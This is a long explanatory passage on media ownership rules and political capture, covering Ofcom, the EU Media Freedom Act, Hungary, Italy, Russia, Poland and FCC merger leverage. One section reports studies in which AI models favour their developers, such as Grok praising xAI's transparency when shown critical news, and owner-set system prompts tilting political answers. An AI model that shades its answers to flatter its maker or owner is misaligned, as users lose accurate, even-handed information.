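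The other rule bars political bodies, and companies they control, from holding a broadcast license. Ofcom relied on it in the case of CGTN, China's international English-language news channel. Star China Media held the channel's British license, but Ofcom found that it only distributed the channel and had no editorial responsibility for it. The law requires a license holder to control the service it is licensed to provide.

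CGTN proposed to transfer the license to another company, China Global Television Network Corporation. Ofcom refused, partly because the application lacked essential information. It also concluded that the new company was ineligible because the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled it. In February 2021 Ofcom revoked the license.

Ofcom was investigating CGTN's programs separately, but it could revoke the license without proving that they were biased. It only had to establish who controlled the channel, which is a narrower question than whether an owner is fit and proper. But the rule does not exclude every state-funded broadcaster. Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, has a British license.

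The revocation also had limited effect. In March 2021 the French regulator accepted that CGTN came under its jurisdiction, and a European convention on cross-border television then allowed the channel to broadcast in the UK again.

### What Article 22 requires

The European Commission reviews large mergers only for their effect on competition, and until recently each country decided whether to examine plurality as well. Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires every member state to examine it.

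National rules must require companies to notify the authorities of significant media mergers in advance, and must set deadlines and objective criteria for the review. The media regulator must carry out the assessment or be "substantively involved" in it, according to *Media mergers*, a summary by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. The reviewers consider plurality, editorial independence and whether the outlets could survive without the deal. A merger that reduces the number of owners may therefore pass if it saves a failing newspaper and protects its editorial independence.

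Many governments were slow to act. CMPF's *Implementation stage of Art. 22 of EMFA* (2026), a survey by a media research center in Florence, gives the position in May 2026, nine months after the obligation began:

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| New law passed | Croatia, Finland, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Existing law possibly adequate | Italy, Portugal |
| Implementation under way | Denmark, Germany |
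| Draft law or proposal | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain |
| No draft law | Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Lithuania, Malta, Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia |

The last group includes countries with some protection under older laws. France already reviews certain broadcasting and press mergers. In March 2026 its highest administrative court rejected a request from civil society groups to make the government implement the Act. Under existing law, the Dutch competition authority consulted the media regulator about a merger between RTL's Dutch business and the publisher DPG, and attached conditions to protect plurality and editorial independence.

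Germany had its own plurality review before the Act. In September 2025 its media concentration commission approved RTL's purchase of Sky Deutschland, which would give RTL about 23% of the television audience, according to Meese's *Commission on Concentration in the Media authorises RTL's takeover of Sky* (2025). German law presumes that an owner has dominant power over opinion at a 30% audience share, or at 25% if it is also strong in related markets. A buyer can learn more from these thresholds than from Britain's undefined standard of "sufficient" plurality. The European Commission approved the same purchase on competition grounds in April 2026.

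### The Hungarian test

The Act's first serious test came from Hungary. On October 31, 2025, the media group Indamedia announced that it had bought Ringier Hungary, which publishes Blikk, the country's most widely read tabloid. A businessman with ties to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government owned half of Indamedia, according to Statement's *Hungary's Media Watchdog Reviews Indamedia-Ringier Deal* (2026). Péter Magyar, then the opposition leader, called the purchase an attempt to consolidate political control before the April election.

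No Hungarian authority reviewed the purchase beforehand. The companies' combined revenue was below the 20 billion forint threshold for notifying the competition authority, and the Media Council declined to open its own review, according to Wolters Kluwer's *When the EMFA Meets the EUMR*. Under Hungarian law the Media Council's opinion binds the competition authority, but that power had no effect here because there was no competition case.

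Article 23 of the Act allows the European Board for Media Services, a body of national regulators, to give an opinion when a country has not assessed a merger that may affect the European market. Media freedom groups had alerted the Board to the Hungarian purchase, according to *The Media Board steps in where no national review exists*, a summary by Luxembourg's regulator, ALIA. On April 10, 2026, the Board concluded that the deal endangered plurality and editorial independence. It found that the enlarged group would have substantial influence over online news and the press, with too little protection for editors.

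The opinion documented the risks, but the Board could not stop or reverse the purchase because, as Wolters Kluwer notes, it had no way to turn the opinion into binding action. National authorities must take the Board's opinions into account and explain any departure from them, but they may still decide differently. This opinion also came more than five months after the deal closed. By early May, after Magyar's party had won the election, Hungary's competition authority had opened an investigation into the circumstances of the purchase.

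## Have ownership rules prevented media capture?

The European Board objected to the Hungarian tabloid deal because it expected the new owner to gain too much influence over the news. Every ownership rule rests on a similar expectation. Research on newspapers and television supports this expectation for some owners but finds that others have little effect on the news. The first studies of AI models are also mixed. Ownership rules have stopped some unwanted buyers but have rarely stopped a government from capturing its own country's media, because a government can exempt its allies or write a new rule to remove an owner it dislikes.

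*The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) traces the word "capture" to regulatory economics. Media researchers borrowed it to explain control that doesn't require censorship laws or direct state ownership.

### Do newspapers follow their owners or their readers?

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) scored 433 daily newspapers, which together had 74% of US daily circulation, by whether their news coverage used language more like that of a congressional Republican or a Democrat. They searched the 2005 Congressional Record for phrases that one party used far more than the other, then counted those phrases in each paper's news coverage. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

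Local readers' political views explained about 20% of the variation in newspapers' slant. The owner's identity explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Newspapers with the same owner differed in slant according to their local readers' views, and executives' political donations did not predict what their newspapers printed. To check that readers were not adopting their newspaper's views, the economists used local church attendance, which predicts political views but which a newspaper is unlikely to change. The relationship between readers' views and slant remained.

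If all media worked this way, limits on owning many outlets would do little for diversity of opinion. But the result is an average across hundreds of papers, most of whose owners wanted to make money and would have lost readers by ignoring local taste. It is weak evidence about the unusual owner who will give up some profit for influence, whom capture rules are meant to stop. Counting phrases also cannot detect a story that a newspaper chose not to run.

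### Sinclair's new stations

The political scientists Martin and McCrain (2019) instead followed television stations through a change of owner. In September 2017, Sinclair completed its purchase of the Bonten Media Group, which had 14 stations, ten of them with their own local news. Martin and McCrain collected transcripts from 743 stations nationwide between June and December and split them into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes. They then compared the change in coverage at the Bonten stations with the change at rival stations in the same cities. This comparison removes the effect of events that affected every station, such as a busy month in Washington.

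After the purchase, the Bonten stations increased the share of their news devoted to national politics by about three percentage points relative to their rivals, roughly a quarter of the average level. The share devoted to local politics fell by about 1.5 points, compared with an average of 12.6% across all stations. The language of their national political coverage also moved to the right, as measured by a method similar to Gentzkow and Shapiro's. The shift was about one standard deviation across local stations, which is large for local news but small compared with the gap between the parties in Congress.

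Viewers did not seem to want the change, which makes it hard to argue that the new owner was only giving them what they preferred. The stations lost about 600 of a typical 25,000 households per program, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. Stations that Sinclair had owned longer had about 7,000 fewer households than their local rivals.

The reason for the change is less certain. Sinclair's new stations increased their coverage of Trump administration scandals about as much as their coverage of foreign policy, which doesn't fit a purely partisan motive. A group also saves money by making one national segment and broadcasting it in dozens of cities. Part of the change may therefore come from the owner's size, and another large owner with different politics might also have cut local coverage. The study covered only a few months after one purchase. However, *Does Local News Stay Local?*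 (2025), which also compares stations before and after Sinclair bought them, cites similar results from a 2021 study by Blankenship and Vargo. Not all other station groups follow this pattern, and some purchases have made the news more local.

The findings on Sinclair are compatible with those on newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro left out wire stories and, where they could, opinion articles, so they measured mostly what each newsroom wrote itself. Sinclair requires its stations to broadcast segments it produces centrally.

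### Berlusconi and the public channels

Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's three largest private television channels and was prime minister for most of the decade after 2001. The government has a large say in appointments at RAI, the public broadcaster, which has three main channels. While in office, Berlusconi therefore had influence over six of Italy's seven national channels.

Durante and Knight (2012) found that news on Italian public television moved to the right after the 2001 election, when control of the government passed from the center-left to Berlusconi's coalition. They also found from surveys that right-leaning viewers became more likely to watch the public channels, while some left-leaning viewers switched from the main public channel to RAI 3, which the left still controlled. The switching partly offset the effect of the new coverage.

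The changes in coverage occurred on channels Berlusconi did not own. His private channels had the same owner before and after the election, so the study cannot isolate the effect of private ownership. The study is good evidence that a government can influence a broadcaster through appointments, which limits on private ownership do not cover. But viewers could switch to RAI 3 as an alternative only because another political camp still controlled it, which supports the case for plurality.

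### Advertising in exchange for coverage

The most detailed evidence on capture itself comes from Hungary. Until 2015 one businessman, Lajos Simicska, a former college roommate of Viktor Orbán, owned most of the private media close to Orbán's party, including the daily Magyar Nemzet. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017), which covers 1994 to 2016, compares where state-owned companies, such as the national lottery, and private companies placed their advertising.

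State companies gave Magyar Nemzet a share of their newspaper advertising about 37 percentage points larger under right-wing governments than under left-wing ones, after allowing for changes among private advertisers. Simicska's group had also bought several billboard companies. After Orbán won the 2010 election, the share of state companies' billboard advertising that went to these companies rose from 30% to more than 80%, while private companies' share stayed below 30%. The paper's conservative values might explain the state companies' newspaper advertising, but not their billboard advertising, because billboards have no editorial line.

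Szeidl and Szucs then checked whether coverage changed along with the money, by counting the share of articles each month that mentioned a known corruption scandal:

| Event | Advertising by state companies | Articles on corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Simicska's business partner buys the free daily Metropol, 2011 | Metropol's share of print advertising rises from 20% to 50% in a month | Not measured |
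| Simicska and Orbán fall out, 2015 | Share going to Simicska's two dailies falls from 60% to 20% | Magyar Nemzet: up 1.25 points |
| News site Origo gets a new editor | Origo's share rises 17–21 points | Down 0.5 points |
| A firm with ties to an Orbán ally buys Origo, 2016 | Origo's share is 49–61 points above its original level | Down 1.65 points |

The figures for Origo are relative to private advertisers and to Index, the other leading news site. The changes in corruption coverage look small because such articles made up only a few percent of the total. After the quarrel, Magyar Nemzet gave corruption about 70% more space than a right-wing daily unaffected by the quarrel.

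Two of these four events involved no change of owner. Simicska still owned Magyar Nemzet when it began to cover more scandals. Deutsche Telekom's Hungarian subsidiary still owned Origo when the site received its new editor and more state advertising, so a foreign parent did not keep it independent. A regulator that reviewed only transfers of ownership would have had nothing to examine in either case.

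Simicska may have turned his paper against the government out of anger, and might have done so even if the state advertising had continued. Szeidl and Szucs (2021, *Econometrica*) used a statistical model to separate the owner's views from the exchange of favors, and concluded that both mattered. They also found that state advertising can affect who owns the media, because it makes outlets more profitable for investors close to the government. In an earlier draft, they expected that regulating government advertising would significantly reduce capture. An ownership limit would not stop a government from using advertising to pressure outlets.

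### Do AI models share their developers' politics?

Researchers have begun to ask the same question about AI developers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then asked the same model, in a new conversation, how favorable each description was. This method avoids asking models directly for their opinions, because the answers to such questions tend to vary with the wording.

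The largest differences were by language and region. Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favorable to Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders, while American models prompted in English were more favorable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians. Among American models, Google's Gemini favored figures associated with equality and the environment, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favored those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

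This seems to match the companies' reputations, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Musk did not own, were ideologically similar to Grok. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify the causes because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. The study therefore shows that models differ by developer, but not whether owners, training data or something else caused the differences. Later results also disagree on the ranking. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how closely models aligned with left-wing and right-wing reporting, and found that Gemini leaned right and GPT was the furthest from it on the left.

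The contrast was much sharper in a test before the 2026 midterm elections. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. Local politics made limited difference, with GPT choosing the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok choosing the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

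OpenAI objected that the researchers had used an interface for software developers, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The models were also told not to hedge, which forced choices they might otherwise have declined to make. Grok's choices depended heavily on what it found online. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts from X, Musk's social network, in 41%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access, and that the researchers found extra, normally invisible instructions in some of its requests. Grok's answers fit Musk's politics, but the test cannot establish that he ordered them. OpenAI has no comparable owner whose views would explain GPT's answers.

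In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models are lenient toward the company that made them, a question closer to an owner's private interest. Using a method they had registered in advance, they gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 prompts, and had other AI models grade how favorable the answers were. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were always favorable to it and always unfavorable to its competitors.

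xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04, all far beyond what chance would produce. The researchers found no such effect for Alibaba, Meta or Google. In one example, they gave Grok an article about its habit of consulting Musk's opinions and asked what the reader should do about xAI. It replied that no changes were needed and praised the company's transparency.

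Finke and Casper do not know why this happens. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, or it might cause the partiality unintentionally, for instance by training on text written by its own employees. The newest model from each of the four companies showed the least partiality, which could mean that developers are correcting the problem or that newer models are better at recognizing a test. The effect is too small for a user to notice in a single conversation.

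### Musk's changes to Grok

Grok provides more direct evidence of one owner's influence. In 2025 a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, a favorite concern of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

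xAI made many of these changes through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. In July 2025 it added an instruction to assume that some media information was biased. Users soon reported a tilt to the right, including an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental", according to Fortune (2025). That month Grok also began calling itself "MechaHitler", as NPR reported, and xAI withdrew some of its changes after offensive answers.

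The New York Times tested the effect of these instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mainly those on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025). Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok closer to neutral again.

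This is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies because the reporters repeated the same questions under different instructions. It shows that xAI's instructions changed Grok's political answers. The evidence for Musk's personal role is the timing, since the changes often followed his complaints. Some answers moved away from what Musk wanted, which suggests that he could not simply dictate them.

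Grok may sometimes have favored Musk's views without being instructed to. Users found in July that Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions. Simon Willison, a software developer, thought the model had probably inferred that it should do this, because its published instructions called for sources representing all sides (Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*). xAI then changed the prompt. In another case, Grok's prompt did include an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's head of engineering blamed an employee for adding it, and the company removed it.

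Outsiders can test a system prompt more easily than training data. Musk publicly asked X users for "divisive facts" to train Grok on, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), but nobody outside his company, xAI, can retrain the model without them and compare the results. Not every xAI product is clearly more slanted than its rivals. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four AI models to rate articles about politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. The models rated a substantial share of the articles in both as biased.

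Musk controlled xAI throughout 2025, so a review of changes in control would not have covered any of these episodes. They also happened much faster than the changes at Sinclair's stations. A new system prompt can alter the answers given to every user overnight, without the company replacing any staff.

### Hungary's national strategic merger

Orbán returned to power in 2010 with a two-thirds majority. According to 444.hu's *The Art of Media War* (2022), he saw the media as a battlefield, partly because he had lost the 2002 election while in office. By 2014 his allies had built a large private media group through purchases such as Metropol and official help for the radio station Class FM, according to the Hungarian media research group Mérték (2014).

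Hungary had merger rules throughout this period, and the Media Council, whose members Orbán's party had chosen, used them against other owners. In 2011, citing media plurality, it refused to let the foreign publishers Ringier and Axel Springer merge their Hungarian businesses. They won approval in 2014 after selling several titles, including the left-wing daily Népszabadság, to an Austrian investor. In October 2016 the new owner stopped publishing Népszabadság, and within weeks it sold the paper's publisher to a company linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Orbán and the mayor of his home village. No one has proved that the council planned this outcome, but its 2011 decision helped to move a critical newspaper out of the hands of an established foreign publisher.

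Orbán's allies owned so many outlets that a merger among them might have failed an honest review. In November 2018 they donated more than 400 outlets, including Origo, to a new body called the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). The government then issued a decree declaring the merger to be of national strategic importance, using a power it had added to the competition law in 2013. The decree exempted the merger from review by the competition authority, and therefore from the Media Council's opinion. The Constitutional Court upheld the decree in 2020.

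Orbán had appointed or approved most of the officials who would have reviewed KESMA, so they might well have allowed it anyway, but they would have had to publish reasons that a court could examine. The exemption suggests that even a weak review can be inconvenient for a government, and that review offers no protection if the government can exempt a deal from it.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election even though this network was still in place, so capturing most of the media did not guarantee victory. The competition authority then began to investigate the Indamedia purchase, possibly because of the change of government or because of the European Board's opinion, published two days before the vote. An investigation doesn't undo a merger, and KESMA's outlets had by then been under common control for more than seven years.

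### Italy writes the limit around an owner

Italy's first general law on private television, passed in 1990, allowed one owner to hold up to three national channels, the number Berlusconi already had. Five ministers resigned in protest at the government's handling of the law. In 1994 the Constitutional Court ruled that the limit was too generous to protect pluralism, but his company kept all three channels while parliament prepared a replacement.

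A 1997 Italian law limited each owner to 20% of national channels, which would have forced one of Berlusconi's channels, Rete 4, to move to satellite. The law left the date to the regulator, which did not set one. The Constitutional Court then imposed a deadline of December 31, 2003. Berlusconi was prime minister by then, and a week before the deadline his government issued a decree that kept Rete 4 on the air.

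In 2004 his majority replaced the old limit with a cap of 20% of the revenue of an "integrated communications system", which covered television, newspapers, books, cinema, advertising and other businesses. The larger the total, the more one company could earn before reaching 20%. For example, if television earns €8 billion a year and the whole system earns €25 billion, an owner with €4 billion of television revenue has half of the television market but only 16% of the system, and so complies.

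Italy's ownership laws stopped Berlusconi from adding a fourth channel but did not reduce what he already owned. The court prolonged the dispute over the fourth channel for a decade. Competition eventually weakened his influence on viewers. Italian regions switched to digital television at different times between 2008 and 2012, and viewers gained many new channels. Berlusconi's coalition lost votes in regions that had switched, relative to those that had not yet done so.

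### Russia's 20% cap

The Russian government gained control of the main television channels long before it restricted foreign owners. In 2001 the state gas company Gazprom took over NTV, the largest independent channel, in a dispute over its owner's debts. Domestic ownership gave journalists little protection after that. In March 2014 the Russian owner of the news site Lenta.ru dismissed its editor after a warning from the media regulator, and most of her staff resigned.

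Foreign companies still owned parts of the press, and they had less to fear from the Kremlin because most of their business was elsewhere. In October 2014 Russia passed a law limiting foreigners to 20% of any media company from 2016. Foreigners could previously own up to half of a large broadcaster and all of a newspaper. The law counted Russians with a second citizenship as foreigners and applied to existing owners, who had to sell or restructure.

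In 2015, Axel Springer sold the Russian edition of Forbes to a local publisher, who said the magazine had been too political. That same year, the Finnish company Sanoma, the Financial Times and Dow Jones sold their stakes in Vedomosti, Russia's leading business daily, to the Russian businessman Demyan Kudryavtsev. In March 2020, Vedomosti got a new acting editor, who soon banned some critical coverage, according to its staff. In May, its own reporters and three other outlets reported that a bank controlled by Rosneft, the state oil company, had acquired the debt that financed Kudryavtsev's purchase. Vedomosti's senior editors resigned in June.

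Foreign owners had other reasons to leave besides the cap. The Russian economy was in recession, the ruble had collapsed, and Sanoma had been looking for a buyer before the law passed. But the law gave every foreign owner a deadline, which weakened their bargaining position, and it excluded other foreigners from bidding for control. The cap resembles the American limit of 20% on direct foreign holdings in a license holder. But an American owner who buys out a foreigner can go to an independent court if the government retaliates against its newsroom, a protection Russian owners lacked in 2015.

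### Poland's bill against TVN

Poland barred companies from outside the European Economic Area (EEA) from owning more than 49% of a broadcaster. The American company Discovery complied by holding TVN, whose news channel TVN24 often criticized the government, through a Dutch subsidiary. In August 2021 the lower house of parliament passed a bill that would have extended the limit to EEA companies controlled by a parent outside the EEA. TVN was the only major broadcaster the bill would have affected.

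The bill's supporters said that hostile states could use a loophole in the existing cap. The loophole was real, but supporters had shown little interest in it until TVN's license came up for renewal. The broadcasting regulator delayed that renewal for more than a year and approved it only days before the license expired.

The opposition-controlled Senate rejected the bill, and the lower house overrode the Senate. President Andrzej Duda, who came from the same political camp as the government, vetoed the bill in December. He cited a 1990 investment treaty with the United States, and he also faced pressure from Washington and from large street protests. TVN survived because its foreign owner had the backing of a powerful government. A Polish owner could not have relied on an investment treaty.

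In 2021 the Polish government gained control of 20 of the country's 24 regional dailies through an ordinary purchase, when the state-controlled oil company Orlen bought Polska Press from its German owner. Poland's competition authority approved the deal, and Orlen soon replaced most of the editors. Orlen had almost no media business, so the purchase added little to market concentration, and the authority had little reason to object on competition grounds. A test of plurality or political independence might have given it a reason to object.

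### When did the rules work?

The clearest successes involve buyers who could not change the law. Britain's ban on foreign state control kept an Abu Dhabi-backed fund from taking over the Telegraph, and its plurality review would have forced Fox to give up Sky News. In both cases the government accepted a restriction on a deal it could have approved, and officials had to give public reasons. Hungary, Italy and Poland also had regulators, courts and elections, but their ruling parties either benefited from the media outlets involved or wanted to control them.

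These cases are not a fair sample. Researchers study Hungary and Russia because capture happened there, and a country where ownership limits deterred someone from attempting it would attract much less attention. Deterred takeovers leave almost no record, since no one files an application or issues a refusal. Researchers therefore cannot calculate how often the rules succeed.

One way to estimate a rule's effect is to look at what happens when it ends. Clear Channel's rapid growth after 1996 suggests that the old radio limits had kept companies from expanding. Consolidation is easy to measure this way, but capture is harder because a new owner may take years to change the coverage, and the political shift that removes a rule may also change how journalists behave.

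The cases suggest that it matters whether a rule applies to future purchases or to existing owners. The British ban stopped a purchase but gave the government no say over who bought the Telegraph instead, beyond the ordinary merger review. The Russian law forced owners to sell by a set date, and the Polish bill would have done the same to TVN. A forced sale lowers the price, and a government that can also keep out bidders it dislikes can largely choose the next owner. Exempting existing owners avoids that danger, but it also protects whoever became powerful before the rule was written, as happened in Italy.

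## What happens when the reviewer uses its power for political ends?

A government can use its existing power over mergers to put pressure on media companies. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, three weeks after Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit brought by President Trump. The FCC denies any connection, and no published document proves one. But Paramount had strong reasons to please the administration, and the FCC had many legal ways to delay the merger.

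### Why approval gives leverage

The FCC has no binding deadline for reviewing a merger, but merger agreements and the loans that fund them usually have an end date. The FCC can therefore defeat a deal by waiting, or by ordering a hearing, as it did with Standard General's bid for Tegna. As a result, it rarely has to refuse a deal and defend that decision in court.

The public-interest test also widens what officials can ask for. In an antitrust review, a company can answer that a demand has nothing to do with competition, but the FCC can count promises about jobs, local news or hiring as benefits of a merger. The FCC's order approving the Skydance deal, *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), requires a benefit to be related to the transaction, verifiable and likely to reach consumers, though the FCC itself decides whether a promise meets that standard.

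Courts rarely review such promises. The Communications Act forbids the FCC from censoring broadcasters, so a company could challenge an order to change its news coverage. If the company volunteers the same change in a letter, it has no reason to sue, and outsiders who sue will struggle to show that the promise harmed them.

### The case against CBS

In October 2024 the CBS program *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Kamala Harris, then vice president and the Democratic candidate for president. Trump sued in federal court in Texas over the editing of one of her answers. He asked for $10 billion and later $20 billion, according to Axios' *Paramount agrees to settle Trump lawsuit for $16 million* (2025). The Center for American Rights, a conservative law firm, complained to the FCC that CBS had broken the FCC's policy on news distortion, which forbids stations to falsify news deliberately.

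CBS News reported that Jessica Rosenworcel, the outgoing Democratic chair of the FCC, dismissed the complaint in January 2025. Trump made Brendan Carr chairman that month. Carr revived the complaint, and CBS gave the FCC the unedited transcript. In March, CBS asked the Texas court to dismiss the lawsuit. In April, Trump publicly urged Carr to "impose the maximum fines and punishment" on CBS.

The FCC was reviewing Skydance's purchase throughout this period. Paramount settled at the start of July. It agreed to pay $16 million, which would cover Trump's legal fees, with the rest going to his presidential library, but the settlement did not include an apology, according to TV Technology's *Paramount Settles Trump Lawsuit for $16 Million*. Some legal scholars and the Wall Street Journal's editorial board had called the suit frivolous and expected CBS to win.

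Clay Calvert, a First Amendment expert at the center-right American Enterprise Institute, said Trump had been able to "leverage the power of the FCC" (quoted in Communications Daily's *CBS Reaches 16 Million Settlement With Trump* (2025)). This is plausible, since the settlement cost 0.2% of the $8 billion deal and was worth paying to remove even a small risk to the merger. But companies also settle weak lawsuits for other reasons. ABC had agreed in December 2024 to give $15 million to Trump's library to end a defamation suit, though that suit was stronger because an anchor had misstated a jury's verdict.

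The FCC did little to find out whether the settlement and the merger were connected. Project Rise Partners, which also wanted to buy Paramount, cited press reports that the proposed president of the merged company had pushed CBS to settle. Skydance denied improper involvement, and the FCC ruled that news reports alone did not justify an inquiry. The FCC also rejected another objector's motions to obtain documents and reopen the record, saying in a footnote that the lawsuit was unrelated to its review.

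### What Skydance promised

On July 22, Skydance's general counsel sent Carr a letter promising that the company's news and entertainment would include viewpoints from across the political spectrum and that CBS's reporting would be "fair, unbiased, and fact-based". For at least two years, an ombudsman would evaluate complaints of bias and report to the company's president. Skydance also promised to have no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs and confirmed that Paramount had ended its own.

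The commissioners approved the merger two days later by a vote of two to one. The FCC had invited the public to comment on the promises Standard General made about the Tegna deal in 2022.

The Center for American Rights asked the FCC to attach conditions on political bias and diversity programs to the merger of Skydance and Paramount, and suggested an ombudsman. In January 2025 the companies replied that any condition on viewpoints would be an attack on the First Amendment. Six months later they volunteered much of what the Center wanted. The FCC formally denied the Center's petition, but pointed out that the company had committed to viewpoint diversity, as the Center had asked.

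In the same order, the FCC told Hollywood unions that the First Amendment prevented it from requiring a minimum amount of union-made programming, yet it welcomed Skydance's promise about the political balance of programs. The legal difference is that Skydance offered its promise, while the unions wanted the FCC to impose a condition. This difference means little if the company believes it must make the offer to win approval. A reviewer with similar power over AI developers could seek promises about the political balance of a model's answers.

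It is also unclear how far the commitments bind the company. The FCC described its approval as "not conditional" in a footnote, but it called the commitments "firm and definite" and made its final conclusion subject to them. The FCC left the news-distortion complaint open, which gave it some leverage over CBS even after the merger.

### Jimmy Kimmel and the Nexstar deal

In September 2025 Nexstar was preparing to seek approval to buy Tegna, a purchase that would exceed the limits on station ownership. On September 15 the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel wrongly implied that the man suspected of killing the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was aligned with Trump's supporters. Two days later Carr said on a podcast that companies could act against Kimmel or "there is going to be additional work for the FCC ahead", according to a letter from Senator Warren and colleagues to Nexstar and Sinclair. He added,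 "We can do this the easy way or the hard way."

Within hours Nexstar announced that its ABC affiliates would stop showing the program. Sinclair also dropped it, and ABC suspended it. The next day Trump said that networks that gave him bad publicity should perhaps lose their licenses, and that the decision would "be up to Brendan Carr". *Who Owns the Airwaves?*, a law school commentary by Polisar, reports that viewers boycotted Disney, which owns ABC, and that the program returned after six days.

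Nexstar said its executives had made the decision themselves without speaking to the FCC. That may be true, but Carr had made his threat in public, so they did not need to speak to the FCC to know about it. The companies also had commercial reasons to avoid offending conservative viewers. Even so, the threat alarmed some of Carr's allies. Ted Cruz, who had attacked the FCC's handling of Standard General's bid, compared Carr's remarks to the gangster film *Goodfellas*.

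The FCC waived the ownership limits for Nexstar six months later. Broadband Breakfast's *'I Support That Transaction'* reported that Carr had endorsed the purchase before the agency ruled on it. This does not establish that the waiver was a reward, because Carr had called such limits "artificial" before the Kimmel dispute and might have approved the deal anyway. But the possibility of a reward is enough to give a company with a pending application an incentive to please the agency.

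### Carr's defense and Gomez's reply

Carr says he is enforcing duties that Congress attached to broadcast licenses. In a statement published by the FCC (2025), he said Americans no longer trusted the national news media and that Skydance's commitments, if carried out, would help CBS "operate in the public interest". When critics attacked the Nexstar approval, he accused them of disregarding "their broadcast license obligations", according to TheWrap's *Brendan Carr Says Gavin Newsom’s Nexstar-Tegna Opposition Is Driven by ‘Liberal Hollywood Donors’*.

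The argument has a legal basis, since broadcasters have public-interest duties that newspapers and cable channels lack, and an FCC that never enforced them would be ignoring the statute. But "unbiased" has no agreed measure, and the official who judges it serves a president with strong views about his own coverage. Carr has also directed his complaints mainly at networks that Trump had criticized.

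Carr said the Paramount review "ran normal course", according to TheWrap's *Brendan Carr Defends Timing of Paramount Merger Approval*. The review took 321 days from the first public notice, or 251 from a second notice that the FCC issued because the buyers changed their plans for control. Both counts exceed the agency's 180-day target, but Standard General waited about as long just to learn that it faced a hearing. The length of the review is therefore weak evidence of pressure, though the order of events in July is more suggestive.

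Gomez, who cast the vote against the merger, wrote that the FCC had used its power to press Paramount into a private settlement and was imposing "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions". She offered no direct evidence of an instruction to settle. Her claim about the newsroom is better supported because the promises are in the order, although the FCC cited a precedent for the ombudsman.

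That precedent came from the Obama administration. When the FCC approved Comcast's purchase of NBC Universal in 2011, it relied partly on an ombudsman at NBC News whose job was to protect journalists from interference by the network's owners. The CBS ombudsman has nearly the opposite role, handling complaints about the journalists and reporting to the president the owners chose.

### Pressure under a Democratic president

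Franklin Roosevelt's administration provides an older example. Most newspapers opposed his re-election in 1940, and newspapers owned many of the country's radio stations. Roosevelt pressed the FCC's chairman to hold a hearing on this. In March 1941 the agency opened an inquiry into whether newspapers should own stations, and delayed many of their applications for new ones. It closed the inquiry in 1944 without adopting a rule.

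The argument for such a rule was respectable, and the FCC adopted a version of it in 1975, which makes the political motive harder to separate from the policy. Under a broad test, an official who wants to punish a critic can usually find a legitimate public interest that would justify the same decision.

Roosevelt had also tried to control who sat on the commissions. In 1933 he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without alleging any misconduct. Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey was not a neutral expert, since he had close ties to lumber companies in the Northwest, whose industry the FTC had investigated.

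### Capture by industry

A regulator can serve the companies it oversees without any pressure from a president. In December 2025, FCC commissioner Olivia Trusty attended a Kennedy Center gala with tickets worth more than $12,000 that Paramount had given her, five months after she voted for the company's merger. FCC chairman Brendan Carr watched from a private box with Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison. ProPublica reported this from ethics records in an article reprinted in Techdirt's *anna gomez* archive.

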